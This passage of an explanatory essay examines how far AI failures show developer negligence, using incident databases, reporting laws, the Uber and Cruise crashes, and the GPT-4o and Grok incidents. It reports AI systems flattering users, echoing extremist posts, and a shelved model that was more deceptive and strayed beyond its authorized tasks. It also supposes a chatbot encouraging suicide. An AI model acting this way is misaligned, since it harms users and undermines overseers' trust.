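| 1% | 5% | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 4,000 | 2,000 |

B has the higher failure rate unless its failures are more than five times as likely as A's to reach the database. If A is a household name and B is obscure, A's failures are probably more likely to be reported, so B's true rate relative to A's is even higher than the database suggests. If A makes a writing assistant and B makes delivery robots, B's failures may well be five times as likely to be reported, because a robot that knocks someone over in the street attracts witnesses. The two products' uses would not be comparable either, since a paragraph of text and a trip across a city offer very different opportunities for harm.

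Whether the entries favor negligence can also depend on the reporting share. Suppose a typical careful developer gets 50 entries per billion uses and a typical careless one gets 200. Over B's 50 million uses, a careful developer should have 2.5 entries and a careless one 10. For exactly 10 entries, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare independent events, gives a likelihood ratio of (10/2.5)^10 × e^−(10 − 2.5), or about 580. With a ratio that high, negligence would be almost certain at any ordinary base rate.

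If journalists follow B four times as closely as the typical company, a careful developer in B's position should have 10 entries and a careless one 40. The same 10 entries would now favor the careful developer by about 10 million to 1. Both figures look precise only because the calculation assumes that the reporting share is known. Nobody knows how closely journalists follow B to within a factor of four, so neither figure is very reliable.

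Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates unless they have a sound measure of exposure and account for bias in coverage. They add that a high count for a company does not necessarily measure culpability, since it may only reflect a broad range of products or a change in how editors label entries.

### Missing causes and missing precautions

Even with a perfect count of failures, an outsider would not know what caused them. Paeth and colleagues point out that an AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not otherwise have happened, which database editors often cannot establish. News reports seldom describe the AI model, its settings or the system around it, so editors may be unable to tell whether two crashes of the same car model came from the same fault.

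In one method of labeling AIID incidents, users record the technical causes of a failure, mark each as known or only potential, and keep the passages that support their choice. By 2024 they had labeled 188 of the more than 750 incidents. Anyone who uses these labels to argue that a developer should have prevented a failure needs to check which causes are only potential.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators would need to find the cause of an agent's failure: logs of its activity and details of the system and the tools it used. The public databases do not collect this information. In one example, the AIID attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias". That label classifies the failure but does not show whether the developer had tested the chatbot on hostile users before release or had ignored a warning from its own staff.

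Incident databases contain almost no evidence about precautions, because news stories written the day after a failure rarely cover which precautions were available or what they would have cost. A developer that ran a million tests and one that ran none can have entries that look alike.

### What an entry can establish

An entry can still help show that a failure happened. The AIID does not decide whether allegations are true, so an entry's summary is weak evidence, but the documents attached to the entry can be strong evidence. A company's admission or a regulator's finding deserves more weight than a complaint in a lawsuit. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to use words such as "allegedly" in the title where nobody has established the facts.

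The AIID can also show that a failure has recurred. Its editors call a new event a variant if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms as an earlier one. Ten variants from one developer over two years are a reason to ask what the developer did after the first. If ten developers have each had the same failure once, the failure was foreseeable, which makes it harder to excuse any one of them, but it may also be hard for careful companies to prevent.

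An entry is most useful as evidence that later developers had notice of a danger. McGregor argued that once people have listed and shared bad outcomes, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms". In one early entry, a Chinese system for catching jaywalkers publicly shamed a woman who had not crossed the road, because it had recognized her face in a picture on the side of a bus. McGregor advised engineers working on self-driving cars to include such images in their safety tests. A company that sells a similar camera system today and has never tested it on a bus advertisement cannot easily call the problem unforeseeable.

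Looking for such warnings takes little effort. McGregor's search of the new database for "translate" returned 40 reports. One described a man who was arrested because a social network's software had translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". Under Hand's test, an afternoon's search is a very small burden for a company about to release a translation feature.

A developer that had notice of a danger may still have been unable to remove it. In 2020, McGregor thought no technology could reliably prevent that kind of mistranslation, but that a company could reduce the risk by clearly labeling machine translations. A company that released a similar feature the next year without a label would have been easier to fault for the missing label than for the mistranslation.

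The date on an entry can mislead readers about when developers had notice of a failure, because the AIID normally dates an incident by when the harm occurred, not by when the public heard about it. Notice depends on the publication dates of the attached reports. Suppose a gun detector mistakes a gloved hand for a weapon in March, a newspaper reports this in September, and an editor adds the entry in November with a March date. A rival that released its own detector in June had no notice, although the March date suggests that it did.

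### Reports that the law requires

Governments have begun to require developers to report some incidents directly, so these reports don't depend on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing duties as narrow and scattered. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, and apply only to a handful of companies that build the most advanced models, called frontier models. The EU AI Act is broader. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and Article 73 covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education.

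| Law | Deadline | What the developer must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description | Takes effect in January 2027 |
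| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure | An initial report, which may be incomplete, and then a full one | Depends on the timetable for high-risk systems |

Article 73, which creates a duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, was due to apply from August 2, 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, many of them until December 2027. The reporting duty has little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

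Neither American law would have required a report about Kenwood, because Omnilert does not build frontier models and a false alarm at a school is not a catastrophe. A company that these laws do cover need only submit a short description, which does not have to include what it tested before release. The regulator learns about a failure sooner than the public does, but may not learn more about how careful the developer was.

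European incident reports may be more informative. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act's rules for general-purpose models, developers should analyze the root cause of a serious incident, including any safeguards that failed. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

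Outsiders will see little of this reporting. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no mandate to combine or publish these reports, and that the American laws do not require each report to be disclosed publicly. Compulsory reporting also cannot recover information that nobody kept. Paeth and colleagues warn that a developer's logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. More countries may soon require reports, since the regulator that Australia announced in November 2026 is to require rapid reports of AI incidents.

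### Self-driving cars, where the mileage is known

Self-driving cars are the clearest exception to the lack of figures on how much AI systems are used. Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance, so a crash can enter the record even if no newspaper mentions it.

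NHTSA warns against using these reports to rank companies. It does not adjust the totals for the number of cars or the miles they drive. Several companies may report the same crash, and some reports are incomplete or unverified. A company whose cars automatically send it data also learns of more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to complain, so better monitoring can make a company's cars appear more dangerous.

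The missing mileage usually has to come from the companies. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, announced 100 million fully autonomous miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026, according to posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite. With both crash counts and mileage, researchers can calculate a crash rate and compare it with the rate for human drivers.

In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars without a human driver to human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Comparisons of serious crashes are more reliable than comparisons of minor ones, because many human drivers never report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even small collisions.

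Deaths are too rare for even 200 million miles of driving to support a firm conclusion. By the rule of three, a company with no fatal crashes over that distance could be 95 percent confident only that its rate was below 1.5 per 100 million miles. American drivers as a whole have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the company's record would not prove that its cars were less likely than human drivers to kill someone.

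### A good rate and a single crash

A low crash rate is evidence that a company is generally careful, so it lowers the prior probability of negligence. It is much weaker evidence of care in the work that led to a particular crash, because the rate averages over every mile, including miles the company drove with carefully tested software.

Suppose a fleet normally has one serious crash per 10 million miles, far fewer than human drivers would have. Over 200 million miles, it should have 20. The company once rushes out an update without its usual tests, and for the next million miles the cars crash five times as often. The expected number of crashes in that period rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises the expected total from 20 to 20.4, a change too small to detect in the overall rate. Yet if a serious crash happens during that million miles, the probability that the untested update caused it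 is 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent.

Comparing the cars with human drivers also doesn't settle whether the company was negligent, because Hand's test can require a precaution however safe the product already is. If a $10,000 test would have prevented a crash that cost $1 million, and the company had good reason to expect a crash of that kind, skipping the test was careless even if the cars were ten times as safe as human drivers. In the roller coaster case, the employee's record of correct braking likewise made no difference.

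A good safety record can strengthen the inference of negligence from some crashes. If carefully developed cars almost never hit a parked truck in daylight, such a crash can be strong evidence of negligence, as with the airliner that disappears in good weather. A crash in which another driver runs a red light and hits the car from the side is weak evidence of negligence, since even the most careful company could seldom have prevented it.

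Telling these cases apart requires the car's sensor data, its software version and the company's test records from before the crash. Investigators obtained some of this information after the Uber and Cruise accidents.

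## What investigations of single failures found

### The Uber test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running self-driving software that Uber was still developing, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The next day, after seeing video from the car, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said Uber was likely not at fault. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) quotes her as saying that "it would have been difficult to avoid this collision".

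Moir's guess was reasonable given what was known then. It was night, and Herzberg wore a dark coat and was crossing outside a crosswalk. A carefully developed car might have hit her too, so the death alone was fairly weak evidence against Uber. When the police released the video two days later, Fortune (2018) noted that it raised new questions about Moir's account.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, took 20 months to finish *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report explains why the video was misleading. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who went there at the same hour found the street much brighter than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving slowly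 toward a colleague with a bicycle could see the colleague from 637 feet away.

The car's own log was more damaging. Its radar had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
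| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her previous locations, so it never identified her steady path across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. When the software detected the danger, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in because false alarms could make the car brake violently. By then the car could not avoid her. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

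A car hitting someone crossing a dark road is weak evidence of carelessness. The evidence is much stronger if the car tracked the person for more than five seconds without braking, which only the log could show.

Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators met jaywalkers routinely, and its training course taught operators to watch for them. The NTSB accepted that experimental software will have gaps like this one. It mainly criticized Uber for removing the backups that could have compensated for them.

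One backup was Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the braking system had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research group got a similar result on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

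The other backup was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. But people are notoriously bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and Uber had reason to know this was true of its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule and fired nine. It had a camera pointed at every operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

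The NTSB therefore listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing causes. Under Hand's test, Uber's failure to watch the recordings looks like the clearest lapse. Uber had already paid for the cameras, and reviewing a sample of each operator's shifts would have cost very little compared with the harm of a death.

Uber's earlier record did not show this. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but another vehicle had hit the Uber in 33 of them, and the Uber had hit something in only two. According to Jones Day (2019), an Arizona prosecutor later found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and did not explain why. That decision does not contradict the NTSB's findings, since a company can be negligent without committing a crime.

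### The Cruise car

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car in the next lane, owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports in January 2024, with many passages of Exponent's blacked out. The Cruise car's initial collision with the woman, the dragging, and the company's disclosure to regulators need separate judgments because each is evidence about different people's work.

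Exponent's timings show that early news stories unfairly blamed the Cruise car for the first impact. They did so partly because the fire department's statement left out the Nissan. The woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the car would have had to start braking by that moment to miss her. It started braking 0.25 seconds before it hit her. A human driver typically takes 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, would typically have needed two to three seconds to react and more than another second to stop.

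The first impact is therefore some evidence against Cruise, but weak evidence. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but did not account for how a collision might affect the Cruise car's lane. Exponent calls this lack of anticipation a contributing factor. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

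The dragging is harder to excuse. A frontal collision with a person should have triggered an emergency stop, but the main sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over to the edge of the road, so it set off again, dragging her, and reached 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. One camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car stopped when one wheel turned differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

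Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. One might expect a careful developer to build in the same caution. But Cruise had a reason for making its cars pull over, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. To judge whether Cruise was careless, one would need to know how often the software had misjudged the point of impact in tests, and whether Cruise had ever tested the software with a person under the car.

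Neither published report answers those questions. Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its work, and Quinn Emanuel excluded Cruise's safety processes. The reports established how the dragging happened but not whether reasonable care would have prevented it. The redactions cover much of the explanation of how the car chose its response to a collision. Stanford CIS (2024), a center at Stanford Law School, criticized the heavy redaction and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

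The worst findings concerned how Cruise dealt with regulators. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Executives were so intent on telling everyone about the Nissan that they didn't mention the dragging. Instead, they played a video of the accident and waited for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

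Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It had reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. But federal prosecutors later charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The company agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve the charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA had separately fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Companies sometimes accept such agreements to avoid a trial, but this one is still a reason to be wary of what a company's own lawyers conclude about its motives.

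The concealment is only weak evidence about how Cruise built its collision software, because executives, lawyers and lobbyists decided how to brief the regulators. It is better evidence about how Cruise monitored its cars. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, but that information did not reach the executives in time. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28.

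### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Families later sued the company over harm they attributed to GPT-4o.

ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a single fawning reply would not have been evidence of negligence. But the problem was obvious within two days of the rollout, which suggests it was common, and even modest testing should catch a common failure. Suppose the old model flattered users in 5 percent of conversations and the new one in 20 percent. A tester who scored 200 conversations with each would expect to find 10 cases with the old model and 40 with the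 new. It was therefore sensible to guess that OpenAI had not tested for flattery.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a good deal of testing. The company had run automated evaluations, tried the update on a small number of users, and had experienced staff talk to the model at length. But none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

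The company thinks several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them, and the new rewards weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

The trial with users had the same weakness as the new reward. Users liked the updated model, and OpenAI took this as a reason to launch. But users would be expected to like a flattering model, so their approval was no evidence that it wasn't flattering them. The only warning came from the informal test, in which some staff said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers were good, and now calls that the wrong decision.

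Whether that choice was negligent depends partly on how often OpenAI's testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, which OpenAI has not published. If they feel uneasy before every launch, a reasonable company could not stop each time. The missing sycophancy evaluation is a better ground for criticism, because OpenAI knew of the risk, already had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, and said within a week of the rollback that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

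### Changes outside the model at xAI

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A flaw in training seldom makes a model start returning to one political subject overnight, so many observers suspected that someone had changed Grok's instructions. xAI confirmed in a statement on X that someone had made an unauthorized change at about 3:15 that morning to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each user's message. The change had bypassed the company's usual review.

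The lapse here was in controlling who could alter a live product, not in training data or model evaluation, but that control is also part of the development process. A similar lapse had occurred in February, when, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee told Grok without approval to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May failure, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, began publishing its prompts, and said it would set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

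On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. Many people blamed an instruction in its published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Four days later, xAI instead blamed an update to code outside the language model, which it said had restored old instructions for 16 hours. The company said it had tested these individually and found that the ones responsible included instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to echo extremist posts.

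xAI emphasized that the fault was independent of the underlying model. That is relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust the model in another product, but it does not help the company against a charge of negligence. The July failure is stronger evidence of carelessness than the May one because xAI had just had two warnings that small changes to Grok's instructions could do great damage. A check that ran a few hundred typical posts through the bot after every change to its code or prompt would probably have revealed the problem within minutes.

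### When tests stop a release

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

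Finding those behaviors before release is evidence that the developer tested the model, because a developer finds such behavior only if it looks. If the public had found them in a released product, many people would have concluded that nobody had tested it. Suppose that 60 percent of careful developers and 10 percent of negligent ones hold back a model at some point because of bad test results. If 20 percent of developers are negligent, learning that a particular developer held back a model for this reason lowers the probability that the developer is negligent from 20 to 4 percent.

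The bad outputs can still be evidence of poor training. A model that deceives its testers may have learned to do so from badly designed tasks, and a company that had to shelve one model after another would raise doubts about how it trains them. But under Hand's test the company's duty is to prevent harm to other people, and a model that stays in the laboratory causes far less.

If a company sees bad outputs in testing and releases the model anyway, Hand's test applies to the release. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress rather than to block launches, and it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that it kept the promise.

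### How good the first guesses were

The table compares early explanations of five failures with what came out later. It leaves out the dragging in San Francisco because the public did not hear of it until about three weeks afterward.

| Failure | Early explanation | Later finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The crash was hard to avoid | The software and the operator both had time to respond | The car's log, cabin video and phone records |
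| Cruise, first impact | The Cruise car caused it | A Nissan threw the woman into its path | Video and sensor data from the Cruise car |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI had not tested it | OpenAI had tested it, but not for flattery | OpenAI's account of its review |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone changed its instructions | Someone did, bypassing review | xAI's statement |
| Grok, July 2025 | A published line about political incorrectness | Other instructions, which a code update had brought back | xAI's tests of individual instructions |

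Of the five early explanations, one was right, two were partly right and two were wrong. Five famous cases are too few to estimate how often early explanations are right. But the two wrong ones erred in opposite directions, as the police were too lenient with Uber and the press was too harsh on Cruise. Anyone correcting for mistaken first impressions therefore cannot assume that the developer is less to blame than it seems.

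The public guessed better about chatbots than about cars, probably because it had better evidence. Users could compare thousands of answers from GPT-4o and Grok and see the pattern. After each car crash, the public had one event and, at most, a short video. The video that Cruise showed journalists stopped just before its own car hit the woman.

Finding the technical cause was also easier than deciding whether the developer had been careless. Investigators or the companies themselves explained in some detail how each of these failures happened. Only the NTSB looked closely at staffing, supervision and the company's handling of risk, and only its report gives an outsider most of the information needed to apply Hand's test.

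### What investigators look at, and who pays them

Investigations are expensive, so most of them examine severe and embarrassing failures. The many times a Cruise car stopped awkwardly and hurt no one did not lead to a published technical annex. Officials are also more likely to open an inquiry when they already suspect carelessness, so investigated failures may come from worse development processes than ordinary failures do. The Uber report therefore doesn't show that most failures of self-driving cars have similar causes.

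Companies wrote or paid for most of the evidence in these cases. Even the NTSB depended on Uber for the car's log and a playback of its sensor data, although it could check some of this against Volvo's recorders. A company that investigates itself can admit to a small mistake and leave out a larger one, for example by blaming one unauthorized change rather than a general lack of supervision. An admission is more credible when it damages the company. OpenAI had little to gain by disclosing that its testers had felt uneasy, since outsiders would probably never have found out.

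A company that commissions an investigation also chooses the questions it covers. Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's employees and documents, but its task was to find out what Cruise had told officials. When investigators have not looked for carelessness, readers can easily mistake a long report that finds none for evidence that there was none.

An investigator who looks for flaws in a development process will usually find some, because every large organization has them. Suppose investigators would find at least one lapse at 95 percent of negligent companies and 80 percent of careful ones. Finding a lapse would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and would raise the probability of negligence from 20 to 23 percent. Hindsight bias makes the problem worse, since a lapse looks more serious to someone who knows that a death followed.

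In its report on the Uber crash, the NTSB said that Uber applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically, did not test the operator even after the crash, and had no proper policy on fatigue. It also found that neither drugs nor operator fatigue played any role in the crash. These shortcomings are some evidence that Uber was lax in general, but a charge that its negligence killed Herzberg has to rest on other lapses.

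Investigators can guard against this by testing whether correcting a lapse would have changed the outcome, as Volvo did in its simulation of the emergency brakes and xAI did in its experiments with Grok's instructions. They could also examine a few similar companies that have had no accident. If half of those companies also tested their cars with one operator and seldom watched the recordings, Uber's practices would look closer to the industry norm. That would not prove the practices were reasonable, but it would show how much the crash, rather than the practices, set Uber apart from its rivals.

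### Whether a quick fix proves that the precaution was cheap

Companies often fix a problem quickly after a failure, and critics ask why they didn't fix it before. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night after the rollout and restored the old version in about 24 hours. A fix that takes a day makes the burden of the precaution seem tiny.

This argument confuses the cost of repairing a known problem with the cost of finding an unknown one. Suppose it costs $10,000 to test for and fix any one kind of bad behavior, and that 300 kinds seem equally likely before a launch. Covering them all would cost $3 million, while fixing the real problem after users have identified it would cost $10,000. Hand's test should use the smaller figure only if the developer already had reason to single out that problem. OpenAI did have reason, because its staff had been discussing sycophancy. The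 speed of the rollback adds almost nothing to the case against OpenAI, since restoring an old version is easy whatever was wrong with the new one.

A fix can also have hidden drawbacks. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it left Volvo's emergency braking on. Engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and settled which system's braking commands took priority. This is good evidence that the two systems could work together, but the change came after a nine-month halt and with Volvo's help. Uber also removed the one-second delay before braking and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas the car in Tempe had been going about 45 mph. The same change might have caused many more false alarms at the higher speed.

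Other fixes are more telling. Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It had used two-person crews until a few months before the crash, so it knew they were feasible and roughly what they cost. Restoring a precaution the company had recently removed gives critics a much stronger argument than adding a new one.

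Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence or a defect by pointing to a safety measure that the defendant took after the injury. The main reason is that companies would otherwise have a motive to leave dangerous products unchanged. The rule's drafters also thought that a repair proves little, because a careful company also learns from accidents that were not its fault. They quoted Baron Bramwell, the English judge who had found for the man hit by Boadle's barrel. Six years after that case, he objected to the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

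Bramwell's point can be put as a likelihood ratio. Nearly every company makes changes after a widely reported failure, whether or not it had been careless, so the fact that it made some has a ratio close to one. The details of the change may still be informative, and the rule lets a court admit a later fix to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes this. Uber and Volvo had regarded their two braking systems as incompatible. If Uber had argued in court that nobody could have run them together, a plaintiff could have answered that Uber later did.

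A separate federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident it describes. A plaintiff would have to prove the same facts with other evidence, such as the car's log and the testimony of Uber's employees. Congress wanted the agency to find causes without deciding who should pay, and companies may be more open with investigators whose report cannot be used against them.

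Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury in question. Someone suing over Grok's posts of July 2025 could therefore use the safeguards xAI announced in May to show that the company knew its control over Grok's instructions was weak and had already decided that better control was worth the effort.

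## How courts and statutes treat an AI failure

Someone who sues over an injury from an AI system usually has to prove either that the developer was negligent or that the product was defective. Both are hard for an outsider to prove, so judges and legislators have made rules that let the failure itself replace some of the missing evidence.

### Judging the car by how it drove

In December 2017 a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt belonging to Cruise was traveling at 12 mph in the middle lane of a San Francisco street. It started to change lanes but moved back when a minivan ahead slowed and the gap began to close. Oscar Nilsson, riding his motorcycle between lanes, had moved into the space the Bolt was leaving. The car clipped him and he fell, injuring his shoulder. The police blamed Nilsson for passing when it was unsafe. He sued General Motors, Cruise's owner, and the case soon settled.

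Nilsson's complaint accused the car of driving negligently, as if it were a human driver, and did not mention a flaw in the software. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, uses the case to argue that negligence law can cope with robots. Other scholars had doubted this because nobody could find the fault among millions of lines of code. Casey argues that courts judge human drivers without understanding their brains, and can likewise judge a self-driving car by what it did, which its sensors record in great detail. He compares the software to Boadle's warehouse, because a court can infer that something went wrong inside without seeing it.

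These records can show that a witness was wrong. After Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Tesla hit a truck, the truck driver implied that Brown had been going faster than 85 mph. The car's log recorded a speed of 74 mph. It also showed that Brown had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes when he should have been holding it.

Casey's main precedent is a group of lawsuits over Toyotas that allegedly accelerated on their own because of faulty software. An Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in 2013, although the plaintiffs could not isolate the cause, and Toyota later settled more than 400 related cases. In another case, a federal judge let a driver's claim go forward without proof of a precise software defect, but the judge relied on the driver's testimony "together with other evidence, much of it expert evidence". At the Oklahoma trial, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's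 source code for many months described flaws he had found. These cases support Casey's claim that plaintiffs need not find the exact line of code that failed, but not the stronger claim that they don't need experts.

He also cites 86 accidents in California between 2014 and 2018 involving cars that were driving themselves. None went to trial, and the self-driving car was at fault in only two. This is weak evidence that the method works in hard cases, because when a human driver rear-ends a stopped self-driving car, fault is clear without a theory of inference.

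Casey's argument is weakest when the log shows no human negligence. He would then presume that the robot was at fault, but some crashes happen even though everyone took care. Suppose one in five self-driving car companies is negligent, and that, per mile, the negligent companies' cars cause four times as many crashes in which nobody else did anything wrong as other companies' cars do. After one such crash, the chance that the company was negligent is only 50%. A log also describes the driving, not the development process. Investigators could tell from the log of the Uber car in Tempe that the software had failed badly, but they needed staffing and training records to show that Uber had been careless.

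Like Kaye, Casey sees the inference as a way to encourage good records. He expects companies to keep records because most will clear the manufacturer, but companies also have a reason to withhold those that do not.

### When nobody knows what a careful system would do

Most people know what good driving looks like, but a program that reads medical scans is harder to judge. It may detect patterns that no doctor can see, yet miss a tumor that a student would notice. Casey himself warns against judging robots by human abilities. The Tempe police chief did this when she considered only what a human driver could have seen in the dark.

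Comparing the program with a rival can also mislead a court. Suppose two programs each miss 1 percent of tumors, and their mistakes are independent. Among 100,000 patients with tumors, the hospital's program misses 1,000, and the rival would have caught 990 of those. Almost all of the 1,000 patients could therefore show that the rival would have caught their tumor, even though both programs miss tumors at the same rate. The court needs to know what share of carefully developed programs would have missed the tumor in question.

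English medical cases show how much depends on the judge. In *Saunders v Leeds Western Health Authority*, a healthy four-year-old's heart stopped during a hip operation, and the judge accepted evidence that this does not happen with proper care. In *Ratcliffe v Plymouth and Torbay Health Authority*, a man who suffered unexplained nerve damage after a spinal anesthetic lost his case. One of the judges wrote that res ipsa loquitur is usually of little further use once both sides have called experts. In *Thomas v Curley*, a patient was injured well away from the site of an operation that the surgeon had called uncomplicated. The Court of Appeal agreed that the injury needed an explanation, but said that its reasoning had "nothing to do with res ipsa loquitur".

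A missed diagnosis by an AI program will often resemble *Ratcliffe* more than *Saunders*, because careful doctors also miss some diagnoses. The doctrine still lets patients argue that something went wrong without naming the step that failed, which they could seldom identify in a machine-learning program. But they cannot know in advance whether a judge will accept the argument.

### Proving what the developer did wrong

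In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers a chatbot that encourages a young user to commit suicide. He thinks the family should be able to take its case to a jury on that fact alone. In his view, such extreme behavior strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

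He expects that most families in this position could eventually find evidence of breach, the legal term for a failure to take reasonable care. But the search is expensive and its result uncertain, which lowers the settlement a family can expect and may deter it from suing. Expert witnesses are also hard to find. Many independent specialists who test the most advanced models used to work for the companies that build them and may still own shares in those companies. They also need the companies' permission to test new models.

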